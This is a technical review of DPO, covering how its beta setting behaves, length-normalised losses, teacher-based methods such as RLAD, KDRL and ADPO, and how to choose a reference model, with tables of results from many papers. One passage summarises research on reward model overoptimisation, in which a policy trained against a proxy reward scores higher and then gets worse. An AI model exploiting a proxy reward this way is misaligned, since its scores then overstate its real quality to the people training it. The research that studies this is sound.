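In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) examined how the trained policy changes as beta moves between its extremes. They want the strongest anchor to give the reference model and the weakest to give a policy that reproduces people's preference rates, so that if 75% of people prefer A to B, the policy writes A three times as often as B. They prove that DPO gives the reference model at the strong extreme if every preference rate lies strictly between 0 and 1. At the weak extreme, however, a policy trained with DPO or IPO always writes the single best answer, and no loss in a broad family that includes both can reproduce the preference rates. With one label per pair, DPO does not interpolate between the extremes, because its minimum does not depend on the reference at any beta.

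Hu and colleagues' second criticism concerns prompts on which the reference already matches people's preference rates. Suppose the reference writes A nine times as often as B, and 90% of people prefer A. DPO at beta 1 multiplies the odds by nine again, so the student writes A 81 times as often as B. They prove that any loss in this family that improves the student on prompts where the reference is poor must also move it away from the preference rates on prompts where the reference matches them.

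A developer who wants the best answer every time may welcome the extra sharpening, but one who wants the model to reflect a range of views would not. If the reference is a teacher that has already learned the same preferences, training on the pairs counts those preferences twice.

A third result is that early stopping, weight decay and other limits on training can lead DPO and the anchored objective to different policies. When the reference model gives two answers equal probability and beta is 1, the anchored objective amounts to minimising KL(student ‖ optimum), while DPO minimises KL(optimum ‖ student). The same policy minimises both, but if the student doesn't reach it, they generally lead to different policies, just as forward and reverse KL do in distillation. In a small simulation, the gap between the two results widened with more weight decay. A developer who relies on early stopping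 to keep DPO near its reference therefore can't also rely on the proof that DPO solves the anchored objective.

Hu and colleagues propose a loss called TYPO, which adds a KL(reference ‖ student) penalty to a preference term that doesn't use the reference model. If the reference is a teacher, the penalty is ordinary distillation on the teacher's answers. In a three-answer simulation with almost no penalty, TYPO recovered the true preference rates, while DPO and IPO converged on the most preferred answer. The only test on real preferences used one model with 2.8 billion parameters, so the criticism of existing losses is better supported than TYPO itself. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same three authors and a fourth, makes similar criticisms and proposes another loss without an implicit reward.

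### What happens when developers vary beta

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, using each model's starting point as its reference. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers. The table also shows how often the trained policy itself assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in a held-out pair.

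| Beta | Mistral 7B, score | Mistral 7B, pairs ranked correctly | Tulu 2 7B, score | Tulu 2 7B, pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate text | 68.0% |

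The best values of beta were 0.01 and 0.02, well below the 0.1 that the developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2 had used. A 1.5-billion-parameter model also did best at 0.02. The scores don't change smoothly, so differences of less than a point probably mean little, but they clearly collapse at the low end of the range. Ranking accuracy kept rising as the scores collapsed, so it is a poor guide to quality. When the researchers used a stronger, compatible model as the reference, the best beta rose to 1.

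Liu and colleagues traced the damage to individual tokens. At small betas, the log-probabilities of a few tokens changed by as much as 10 nats on average, which is a factor of 22,000 in probability. Among common tokens, the one that ends an answer lost the most probability, and answers grew longer. For Mistral at beta 0.01, they were about 75% longer than before training. The penalty applies to the log-probability of the whole answer, so it does little to prevent a large change in one token.

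A decline after an early improvement is familiar from reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting one reward model play the part of the human judges and training a second on its labels. As they optimised a policy against the second model, the first model's score rose and then fell. In the case of reinforcement learning, the score followed

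true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks where log d equals a/b − 1.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss at seven betas each, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. With weak anchors, most runs peaked after a quarter of an epoch and then got worse as the divergence grew. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, got worse almost immediately. IPO drifted less than DPO, as its bounded target would suggest. For DPO, the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward had little relation to the quality of the summaries.

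More recent sweeps agree on the general range of beta but not on a single value. *GAW-PO* (2026) averaged results over 11 benchmarks and found that standard DPO worked best in a narrow range near 0.02, with performance dropping sharply below it. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), whose method collects new answers during training, the middle of three settings, 0.03, gave the best final results. *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025) tested a selective variant of DPO with a 0.5-billion-parameter student and a 10-billion-parameter reference. The best beta was 0.01, and the researchers judged 0.001 too loose and 0.05 too tight. Liu and colleagues got their best results with a stronger reference at a beta 100 times larger, so a large beta is not always best when the reference is a teacher.

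Other researchers let beta vary within a run. *MixDPO* (2026) reviews methods that adapt beta to batch quality or to the ambiguity of a pair, and its own method treats preference strength as a random variable. *SP^2DPO* (2026) uses a language model to set a separate beta for each pair before training, on the grounds that a serious safety violation should have a different beta from a minor point of style.

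### Beta also changes the learning rate

*SP^2DPO* describes larger betas as producing stronger updates and smaller ones as keeping the student closer to the reference. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) also treats a larger beta as more pressure to optimise preferences. The anchored objective implies the reverse, but short runs can behave as the two papers describe.

Setting beta too low can keep the student close to its reference, because the DPO gradient has a factor of beta in front. With plain gradient descent, halving beta halves the first update of a student that starts as its reference. Kruzhilov confirmed this proportionality to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. In the stopping model, the student never moves if beta is at most twice the tolerance. It moves farthest when beta is about 4.6 times the tolerance, and less far above that. In a sweep on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model,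 the final divergence peaked at 0.83 nats per token with beta at 0.002, compared with 0.54 at beta 0.01. At the smallest values, the model hardly moved. The AdamW optimiser rescales gradients, which hides much of this effect until beta is very small.

The same entanglement makes losses misleading, because the DPO loss depends only on the product of beta and the change in margin. At beta 10, a half-nat increase in margin lowers a pair's loss from 0.69 to 0.007, while at beta 0.001 a 100-nat increase lowers it only to 0.64. Kruzhilov trained two models with almost identical validation losses, one at beta 0.01 and the other at 0.02 with half the learning rate. Their divergences from the reference differed by a factor of about three, and their AlpacaEval 2 win rates by about 14 percentage points. Dividing the loss by beta and subtracting a constant removes the problem without changing the optimum,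 but the learning rate must then be multiplied by beta to keep the updates the same.

When beta changes partway through a run, the result can depend on its earlier values as well as its final one. *The Viscosity of Logic* reports that two training paths ending at the same beta produced models with measurably different results on fixed tests of ability. A value chosen from a schedule may therefore not work as a constant setting.

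### Length-normalised losses

Some developers report betas hundreds of times larger because they use a different loss. *Olmo 3* (2025) divides each answer's log-ratio by its length in tokens before taking the difference, and sets beta to 5 for all three models whose settings it lists. Its developers tuned the learning rate and the amount of data instead of beta, and found that performance declined when they trained beyond a point that depended on the task. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tried 5 and 10, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used 5 for seven open models and 0.5 for an eighth.

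If both answers have the same length, dividing the normalised beta by that length gives the ordinary beta. A normalised beta of 5 corresponds to an ordinary beta of 0.02 for answers of 250 tokens and 0.01 for answers of 500, the values at which the ordinary sweeps found their best results. The original DPO loss adds up the log-probabilities without dividing by length, although *When Data is the Algorithm* describes the objective as inherently length-normalised. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes the two versions. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searched beta values from 0.01 to 0.3 for ordinary DPO and from 0.3 to 3 for its normalised variant.

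When the answers differ in length, normalisation divides the term beta × log Z by a different number for each answer. The term therefore no longer cancels, and the loss no longer follows from the anchored objective. Longer answers also get a weaker anchor per nat. But normalisation prevents the student from reducing the loss simply by exploiting differences in length. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used it for this reason, since most of the 647 pairs concerned style, and length alone could have separated the better answers from the worse ones. The paper set beta to 0.5 and added a term that keeps the preferred answers probable.

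### Choosing a value

A developer can choose beta in five steps.

1. Check whether the code adds up log-ratios or averages them over tokens. For sums, try 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. For averages, multiply these values by the typical answer length. With a separate teacher, extend the range to 1 or higher.
2. Count the labels for each pair. If there is only one, consider IPO or label smoothing, and remember that ordinary DPO will stay near its reference only if training stops in time.
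3. Try at least two learning rates at each beta, and save several checkpoints in the first epoch, including one in the first quarter.
4. Compare the checkpoints by the quality of new answers to held-out prompts, together with their length and the KL divergence from the reference. Estimate the divergence from the student's own samples. Don't choose between betas by their DPO losses.
5. If two settings perform about equally well, take the larger beta. For Mistral, raising beta from 0.01 to 0.02 cost Liu and colleagues 0.2 points, while lowering it to 0.005 cost 3.9.

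If the student is its own reference, beta is probably too high when the loss falls quickly but the answers and the divergence hardly change. If they hardly change and the loss stays near 0.69, beta may be so small that the gradients have almost no effect. Raising the learning rate will then make the student change. Other signs that beta is too low are repetitive or steadily longer answers, a falling probability for the end-of-answer token, and quality that peaks early while the divergence keeps rising.

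When the teacher is a separate model, two more things should be measured: the spread of the pairs' weights before training, and the student's divergence from its initial weights as well as from the teacher. If the student's and teacher's margins differ by 30 nats, or just 0.1 nats per token over 300 tokens, a pair's weight at beta 0.1 is 0.05 or 0.95, depending on the direction of the difference. At beta 1 the weight is almost exactly zero or one, so about half the pairs may start with almost no influence. If divergence from the initial weights rises during training but divergence from the teacher does not fall, the student is changing without becoming more like the teacher. A larger beta may not fix this if every pair has only one label.

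## Testing the claim that DPO is the limit of teacher-anchored reinforcement learning

With a very large beta, the teacher-anchored objective turns into distillation. Two papers connect DPO to anchored training differently. In *Reinforcement-aware Knowledge Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe RLAD, a reinforcement learning method with a setting, alpha, that runs from 0 to 1. At one end RLAD is identical to a standard algorithm, and they argue that at the other it closely resembles DPO with a teacher as the reference model. In *ADPO*, Wang (2025) presents DPO as a special case of a more general loss.

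DPO is not a limit of RLAD. RLAD's limit shares only one expression with DPO and lacks the part of the DPO loss that gives the teacher any effect. If DPO were a limit of RLAD, developers could use results from one method to predict the other. That would be useful because RLAD trains on answers that the student writes during the run, which takes far more compute than DPO on a stored set of pairs. ADPO does contain DPO as a special case, although Wang's proof identifies the wrong special case.

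### How GRPO updates a student

RLAD modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. In GRPO, the student generates several answers to the same prompt, and a checker or reward model scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the student generates eight answers to a mathematics problem, and the two correct ones score 1 while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

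Training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the rest. Writing answers is slow, so the training code often takes several gradient steps on each batch. By the later steps, the student differs slightly from the policy that wrote the answers. GRPO measures the difference with a ratio for each token:

ratio = student's current probability / old student's probability

The old student is the version that generated the batch. GRPO maximises the average of ratio × advantage, but clips the ratio to limit how much one batch can change the student. Zhang and colleagues clip it at 0.80 and 1.28. Once a rewarded token's ratio passes 1.28, its gradient is zero and training stops raising its probability. Training likewise stops lowering a penalised token's probability once its ratio drops below 0.80. A rewarded token's probability can therefore rise from 0.50 to about 0.64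 in one batch, for example. In the next batch, the ratio is measured from the new probability, so the token's probability can keep rising.

### KDRL puts the teacher in the penalty

GRPO usually also subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, and the simplest way to add a teacher is to use it as that reference. *KDRL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a student on the GRPO objective minus beta times the student's divergence from the teacher, measured on the student's own answers. This is close to the teacher-anchored objective, except that GRPO divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, and the penalty on each token ignores how that token affects the divergence later in the answer. With a very large beta, KDRL becomes on-policy distillation.

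Xu and colleagues tested that extreme as a separate baseline. Their 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 51.4 on six mathematics benchmarks, and their 7-billion-parameter teacher averaged 72.5. GRPO without a teacher raised the student to 54.6, and on-policy distillation without a reward raised it to 56.1. KDRL with a constant beta of 0.002 reached 56.8. The best result, 57.2, came from lowering beta from 0.005 to 0.001 over the first 80 steps, so that the student began by imitating the teacher and then relied more on the reward. Fine-tuning on the teacher's written answers raised the student only to 51.5.

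Training collapsed within a few steps when the researchers added the teacher's log-ratios to the reward before computing advantages, but it worked when they kept the teacher's penalty as a separate term in the loss. The penalty can still conflict with the reward, because it applies to any token that the student favours more than the teacher does, including tokens in correct answers. When Xu and colleagues applied the penalty only to wrong answers, accuracy was similar and answers were shorter.

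### RLAD puts the teacher in the ratio

Zhang and colleagues wanted the student to follow the teacher only where doing so agreed with the reward. They removed the teacher from the penalty and put it in the denominator of GRPO's ratio, a step they call trust region ratio distillation (TRRD):

ratio = student's current probability / (old student's probability^alpha × teacher's probability^(1 − alpha))

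When alpha is 1, the teacher's factor equals one, which leaves GRPO. When alpha is 0, the old student's probability drops out, and the ratio is the student's probability divided by the teacher's. The paper's Appendix C agrees with the formula, but the main text reverses the two cases and puts GRPO at alpha 0. The main experiments used an alpha of 0.5.

The argument for a DPO-like limit starts from alpha 0 and ignores clipping. It also replaces the ratio with its logarithm, which is a good approximation only when the student and teacher nearly agree. The quantity to maximise is then the average of

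advantage × (log of student's probability − log of teacher's probability)

Take a group of two answers of equal length, one right and one wrong. Their advantages are 1 and −1, and adding up the tokens of both gives

student's margin − teacher's margin

up to a constant factor. The same difference appears inside the DPO loss when the teacher is the reference model. Zhang and colleagues call the two methods "closely related in spirit", and they acknowledge that DPO compares explicit pairs through a sigmoid (the logistic function σ), while RLAD learns from advantages on new answers.

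The comparison with DPO fails simply because the logarithmic form has no sigmoid. The teacher is fixed, so its margin is a constant with zero gradient. Replacing the teacher with any other fixed model would change the value of the objective but not the updates to the student, which would learn only from the rewards. In DPO, the teacher affects the updates because the sigmoid makes the size of each pair's update depend on the difference between the student's and teacher's margins.

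### How the teacher affects RLAD

RLAD as implemented uses the ratio itself, and there the teacher does have an effect. For a token that has not reached the clipping threshold,

gradient = advantage × ratio × gradient of log of student's probability

The teacher changes the size of the update through the ratio and helps determine when clipping stops it, but only the sign of the advantage determines whether the token's probability goes up or down. DPO's reference model likewise affects the size of the update but not its direction.

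The two methods assign weights differently, however. Suppose the teacher gives a rewarded token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.01. At alpha 0 the ratio is 0.02, so the push on this token is one fiftieth of what GRPO would give it at the start of a batch. The student therefore learns rewarded tokens most slowly where it is furthest behind the teacher. In DPO, by contrast, a student whose margin is far below the teacher's gets nearly the full weight. The methods agree more closely on penalised text, where both push hardest against text that the student favours more than the teacher does.

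RLAD's limit also differs from the teacher-anchored objective. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as roughly equivalent to maximising reward minus a mixture of two KL penalties, one towards the old student and one towards the teacher. A true KL penalty would still pull the student towards the teacher when every answer in a group gets the same score, but in RLAD all the advantages in such a group are zero, so the teacher has no influence at any alpha. The researchers count this as a strength, because the student doesn't imitate the teacher when the reward is uninformative.

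| | DPO, teacher as reference | RLAD at alpha 0 | KDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text used for training | Usually stored pairs | Student's new answers | Student's new answers |
| Effect of the teacher | Weights each pair | Weights and clips each token | Adds its own gradient to each token |
| Push on good text where the student lags | Large | Small | Large |
| Effect when all answers score the same | No preference to learn from | None | Student moves towards the teacher |

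DPO has a firmer connection to KDRL than to RLAD. DPO and KDRL both start from the teacher-anchored objective. If KDRL used the unscaled rewards and the full penalty, the two would have the same optimum at the same beta under the assumptions of the DPO derivation, without taking either method to a limit.

### Where the updates stop

At alpha 0, the student's probability for a rewarded token stops rising at 1.28 times the teacher's, and its probability for a penalised token stops falling at 0.80 times the teacher's. If the teacher's probability is 0.5, these limits are 0.64 and 0.40. The 0.64 limit happens to match the GRPO example, but here it stays the same from batch to batch because the teacher does not change. The upper limit has no effect when the teacher's probability is above about 0.78, because 1.28 times that is more than one.

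These limits stop the reward from moving a token's probability too far from the teacher's, but they do not draw the student towards the teacher. If the teacher's probability is 0.5, a rewarded token that starts at 0.9 stays there unless updates to other tokens happen to move it, and a penalised token that starts at 0.1 does not rise. On-policy distillation would move both probabilities towards 0.5.

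RLAD's second restriction, which matters more near the limit, clamps the logarithm of the student's probability over the teacher's to between −1 and 1. This keeps that part of the ratio between 0.37 and 2.72. Zhang and colleagues added the clamp because they found that early differences between student and teacher produced extreme ratios. For example, if the student gives a penalised token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the ratio at alpha 0 is 50.

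For the rewarded token at 0.01, the clamp raises the ratio at alpha 0 from 0.02 to 0.37. That would speed up learning if the code kept the gradient. But the usual clamp function in machine-learning software has zero gradient outside its range, and at alpha 0 nothing else in the ratio supplies one, so the token would get no update. With a teacher probability of 0.5, rewarded tokens would learn only when their probability was between 0.18 and 0.64, which excludes those furthest below the teacher.

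At alpha 0.5, the setting in the main experiments, the same clamp helps because the half of the ratio that involves the old student still has a gradient. Without the clamp, the weight on the token at the start of a batch would be the square root of 0.02, or 0.14. With it, the ratio is 0.61 and half of the gradient remains, so the weight is 0.30. The student can therefore learn tokens with the method that Zhang and colleagues tested that it might never learn in that method's limit.

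Intermediate values of alpha also loosen the persistent limits. At the start of each batch the student and old student are identical, so the ratio is (student's probability / teacher's probability)^(1 − alpha). A rewarded token's probability permanently stops rising when the ratio reaches 1.28, and a penalised token's probability permanently stops falling when it reaches 0.80. The table gives the student's probability at these limits when the teacher's is 0.5 and the clamp is in place.

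| Alpha | Rewarded tokens stop rising at | Penalised tokens stop falling at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | No limit | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | No limit | No limit |
| 1 (GRPO) | No limit | No limit |

The restrictions are tightest for tokens to which the teacher assigns a low probability. Suppose the old student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.05, with alpha at 0.5. The ratio starts above 1.28 even after clamping, so a reward cannot raise the token's probability. If the answer is wrong, the probability can fall to 0.08 in that batch, whereas GRPO would stop it at 0.16. The teacher's probability can block a rewarded change or allow a larger penalty, but it cannot cause a change that the reward does not support.

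Zhang and colleagues measured how often clipping occurred. For a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 3.0% of tokens reached the clipping boundary at step 40, compared with 0.2% under GRPO. By step 160 the share had fallen from 3.0% to 1.9%, which they attribute to the student moving closer to the teacher. Since clipping affected few tokens, much of the teacher's influence may come from the weights on the unclipped tokens.

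### RLAD's experimental results

The first experiments used logic puzzles called Knights and Knaves, in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The students were Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the teacher was the 8-billion-parameter version. Each student wrote eight answers per prompt. The mathematics experiments used about 105,000 training problems and larger teachers for some students. Each mathematics score is the average of nine measures from five benchmarks. Some measures are based on a single attempt, and others on whether any of 32 attempts succeeded.

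| Task and student | Before training | GRPO | KDRL | RLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, 0.6B, up to 8K tokens | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Logic, 0.6B, up to 2K tokens | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Logic, 1.7B, up to 8K tokens | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Logic, 1.7B, up to 2K tokens | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 22.2 | 36.5 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.8 | 61.0 | 64.9 | 66.5 |
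| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 42.1 | 51.2 | 55.1 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B (distilled) | 44.7 | 56.5 | 57.9 | 59.1 |

RLAD had the highest average in every row. But on the smaller logic student with the longer limit, KDRL gained 0.16 over GRPO and RLAD gained 0.18, so most of the benefit came from having a teacher at all. RLAD's extra gain came mostly on the hardest puzzles, where it scored 0.83, compared with 0.75 for KDRL and 0.63 for GRPO. KDRL was slightly better on some of the easier ones.

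The mathematics results suggest that RLAD and KDRL improve students in different ways. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 8-billion-parameter student solved 47.8% of problems on a single attempt with RLAD and 42.1% with KDRL. With 32 attempts, KDRL was slightly ahead, at 86.1% to 85.4%. Zhang and colleagues infer that KDRL's student copies a wider range of solutions from its teacher, while RLAD mainly makes the student's successful behaviour more reliable. That fits RLAD's design, in which the teacher cannot decide on its own whether a token becomes more or less likely.

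The differences between RLAD and KDRL warrant some caution. The researchers chose each mathematics checkpoint by its score on the 2024 AIME, which is also one of the test sets. Leaving out both AIME 2024 measures reduces RLAD's lead over KDRL for the 8-billion-parameter student from 1.6 points to 1.3, so this way of choosing checkpoints does not explain most of the lead. A larger uncertainty is that they measured variation across repeated answers from one trained model, not across repeated training runs. They also describe KDRL with a fixed penalty, although Xu and colleagues got their best result by lowering the penalty during training.

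RLAD takes little more compute than GRPO if the teacher is already available. With an 8-billion-parameter student and a 32-billion-parameter teacher on the same machines, each batch took 567 seconds with RLAD, about the same as with KDRL, compared with 491 seconds with GRPO. The increase is small because the teacher only computes probabilities for text the student has generated, and generating that text takes most of the time.

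### What happens near the limit

Zhang and colleagues varied alpha in a smaller experiment, with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, an 8-billion-parameter teacher and answers of up to about 1,000 tokens. The scores are the percentages of problems solved on the first attempt in GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems).

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 89.1 | 78.5 |
| RLAD, alpha 0.1 | 89.0 | 78.4 |
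| RLAD, alpha 0.3 | 90.1 | 80.3 |
| RLAD, alpha 0.5 | 90.0 | 80.5 |
| RLAD, alpha 0.7 | 89.7 | 80.2 |
| RLAD, alpha 0.9 | 88.5 | 77.4 |
| KDRL, penalty weight 0.001 | 89.4 | 78.9 |
| KDRL, penalty weight 0.01 | 88.9 | 78.8 |
| KDRL, penalty weight 0.1 | 87.2 | 76.9 |

RLAD worked best at middle values of alpha and lost its advantage over GRPO at both ends. If the labels follow the formula, alpha 0.1 is the setting closest to the proposed DPO limit, and there the teacher made no measurable difference to accuracy.

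At alpha 0.9 the ratio is almost the same as GRPO's, but the MATH score is 1.1 points lower. At alpha 0.1 the results match GRPO's to within 0.1 on both sets. This pattern would make more sense if the table used the main text's reversed labels, with GRPO at alpha 0, but random variation between training runs could also explain it. Under either labelling, the setting nearest the teacher-only end did no better than GRPO.

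No run used alpha 0, and no comparison included DPO, with or without a teacher as its reference. The good results at alpha 0.5 are evidence for a mixed anchor on newly written answers, but they don't show how DPO would perform on stored pairs with a teacher as the reference.

### A teacher weaker than its student

Zhang and colleagues also tested a teacher smaller than its student, using the 0.6-billion-parameter model to teach the 1.7-billion one. On the logic puzzles, GRPO without a teacher scored 0.950, RLAD scored 0.946 and KDRL scored 0.910. On GSM8K, GRPO and RLAD both scored 89.1 and KDRL scored 88.2. On MATH, GRPO and KDRL both scored 78.5 and RLAD scored 78.3.

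The gradient explains why RLAD lost so little. A poor teacher can slow down a useful update or clip it early, but it can't make a wrong answer's tokens more probable. KDRL's penalty, by contrast, pulls the student towards the teacher whether the answer is right or wrong. This independence from the teacher also means that RLAD doesn't fit the description of imitation well, because a method that copied its teacher in the limit should suffer more from a bad one as alpha fell. Zhang and colleagues ran this test only at alpha 0.5, so a weak teacher could still do more harm near alpha 0, where the clipping limits are tighter.

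### ADPO contains DPO, reference model included

Wang posted seven versions of *ADPO* between October 2025 and January 2026, and they differ substantially. The abstract of version 7, from January, presents the method as unifying supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and ranking, and reports that it outperformed GRPO by 30.9% on reasoning tasks with Qwen3-1.7B. The formulas and experiments below are from a 2025 version, which gives the unification proof and tests the loss on simulated robots and on artificial choice problems with networks of 8,000 to 260,000 parameters.

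ADPO works on a set of candidate answers to one prompt. Each candidate's score is its log-ratio of student to reference, divided by a temperature called tau. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, turns them into probabilities over the candidates. Training moves these probabilities towards a target distribution that the developer chooses:

ADPO loss = −sum over candidates of target probability × log(softmax probability)

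With two candidates and a target that puts all its probability on the preferred one, this becomes

−log σ((student's margin − reference model's margin)/tau)

This is the DPO loss with beta equal to 1/tau. The equivalence is exact for any reference model, including a teacher, so ADPO does contain DPO.

Wang's proof then makes the reference uniform, so that it gives every candidate the same probability. The reference model's margin becomes zero and drops out, which leaves a reference-free relative of DPO. Wang identifies this loss with the original DPO objective, but the two no longer match because the original includes the reference model's margin.

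The same mistake affects the experiments. Wang's "standard DPO" baseline has no reference model, while the variant called ADPO does. When ADPO uses pairs with one definite winner, it is identical to DPO. In a test with moderately noisy rewards, the baseline scored 0.44 and this version of ADPO scored 0.70 on a measure of how much probability goes to the best of four options. The result compares DPO with and without a reference model, so it cannot show an advantage over DPO.

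Two other choices favoured the variant with a reference. Wang trained the reference briefly on clean data, while the students learned from noisy labels, so the reference could supply information that the baseline lacked. With an untrained reference, the improvement shrank to between 8% and 15%. The score also used the softmax probabilities from the loss, which divide out the reference, whereas a deployed model would choose according to its own probabilities.

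### Using a teacher as both anchor and target

ADPO's general formula leads to a useful warning about distillation. The loss is lowest when the softmax probabilities equal the target, which means that over the candidates

student's probability is proportional to reference model's probability × target probability^tau

If a teacher supplies both the reference and the target, the student's optimal probability for each answer is proportional to the teacher's probability raised to the power 1 + tau. This optimum is a sharpened version of the teacher, in which likely answers become more likely and unlikely ones rarer.

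The earlier teacher gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With tau at 1, the student's optimal probabilities are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. With tau at 0.1, which corresponds to a DPO beta of 10, they are 0.62, 0.29 and 0.09. A stronger anchor reduces the sharpening, and with an infinitely strong anchor the student would match the teacher.

Ordinary DPO counts the teacher twice in the same way if the teacher is the reference model and its probabilities also supply the preference labels. If the aim is to combine a teacher with a separate reward, the target should contain only the reward, and the formula then gives the optimum of the teacher-anchored objective.

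A developer who wants to copy the teacher exactly can avoid the sharpening in two ways. The first is to use the teacher as the target, with a uniform reference and tau at 1, which is ordinary distillation restricted to the candidates. The second is to use the teacher as the reference and make the target uniform. In DPO, a uniform target corresponds to pairs on which half of the labels favour each answer. These labels contain no preference, so the student's margin matches the teacher's at every beta and DPO becomes imitation.

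Wang notes a related problem when an old version of the student is the anchor and also appears in the target. The old student's probabilities then count more than once. As a result, ADPO gives a different policy from Peng and colleagues' advantage-weighted regression, even though the softmax probabilities match that method's target.

### ADPO's distillation experiments

For distillation, Wang trained small networks to control two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. The training set contained 10,000 situations with eight candidate actions each, which Wang ranked by the teacher's estimates of long-term reward. The anchor was either the student's random starting point or a moving average of its recent weights. No run used the teacher as the anchor. The table gives the reward each policy earned and KL(teacher ‖ student), averaged over five training runs.

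| Method | HalfCheetah, reward | HalfCheetah, KL | Hopper, reward | Hopper, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 8,477 | – | 1,170 | – |
| Ordinary distillation | −309 | 30.5 | 37 | 17.0 |
| ADPO, starting point as anchor | 279 | 10.5 | 177 | 7.6 |
| ADPO, moving average as anchor | 167 | 0.62 | 856 | 4.0 |

ADPO beat ordinary distillation on both robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah. One version earned 73% of the teacher's reward on Hopper, but every student failed on HalfCheetah, where the best earned about 3%. Ordinary distillation did so badly on both that ADPO's lead may reflect a weak baseline more than a strong method.

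The HalfCheetah divergences also suggest that measuring imitation on a fixed set of answers can be misleading. The moving-average student was only 0.62 nats from its teacher but earned 2% of the teacher's reward. Wang had rescaled both policies' probabilities to add up to one over the eight candidate actions, so the measurement ignored any other action the student might take.

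## Choosing which model serves as the reference

Developers who run DPO can choose among four kinds of reference model. Most use the student's starting checkpoint. The alternatives are a copy of the student updated during training, a stronger teacher, and the teacher's base model, meaning the checkpoint where the teacher's final training began. Researchers have used the teacher's base model mainly in on-policy distillation, where it helps define the reward.

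| Reference | What the anchor preserves | What the student's log-ratio measures | Memory and compute | Shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | The student's existing behaviour | How far training has moved the student | One pass over the pairs before training | Automatic |
| Updated copy | The student's recent behaviour | Movement since the latest updates | A second model in memory, run at every step | Automatic |
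| Stronger teacher | The teacher's relative preferences between answers | The gap between student and teacher, most of which predates the run | One pass over the pairs with a larger model | Only for token-level comparisons |
| Teacher's base model | What the teacher did before its final training | The student's training mixed with the gap between two different models | In distillation, a third model that scores every new answer | Only for token-level comparisons |

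According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the reference doubles DPO's memory use and forward passes. A developer with a fixed reference and stored pairs can avoid holding both models in memory by computing the reference's log-probabilities beforehand. This doesn't work if the reference is an updated copy, because its log-probabilities keep changing, or in on-policy distillation, because the student keeps generating new text.

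DPO doesn't require the trained model and the reference to share a vocabulary, since each can split an answer into its own tokens and the loss uses only their total log-probabilities for the answer. On-policy distillation requires a shared vocabulary because it compares the two models' probabilities for the same next token. Length-normalised DPO can work with different vocabularies, but the code should divide both totals by the same count, since two tokenisers can split the same answer into different numbers of tokens.

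### The starting checkpoint and updated copies

When the starting checkpoint is the reference, every log-ratio begins at zero and measures only what DPO has changed. Training the student to stay close to this checkpoint helps preserve its existing abilities, but also its mistakes, including any pairs the checkpoint ranks wrongly.

Liu and colleagues tested whether DPO needs this reference at all. Mistral 7B trained with ordinary DPO, at its best beta, scored 16.25 on AlpacaEval 2. A version trained without a reference, which is equivalent to DPO with a uniform one, scored 12.84 and wrote answers about twice as long. A third version, which used the starting model's probability for the answer without the prompt as its reference, scored 13.63. So the reference helped in this test, and it helped more when its probabilities were conditioned on the prompt.

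*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) keeps the reference model but updates it during training. A hard update copies the student's weights into the reference after a fixed number of steps. A soft update moves the reference's weights part of the way towards the student's after every step.

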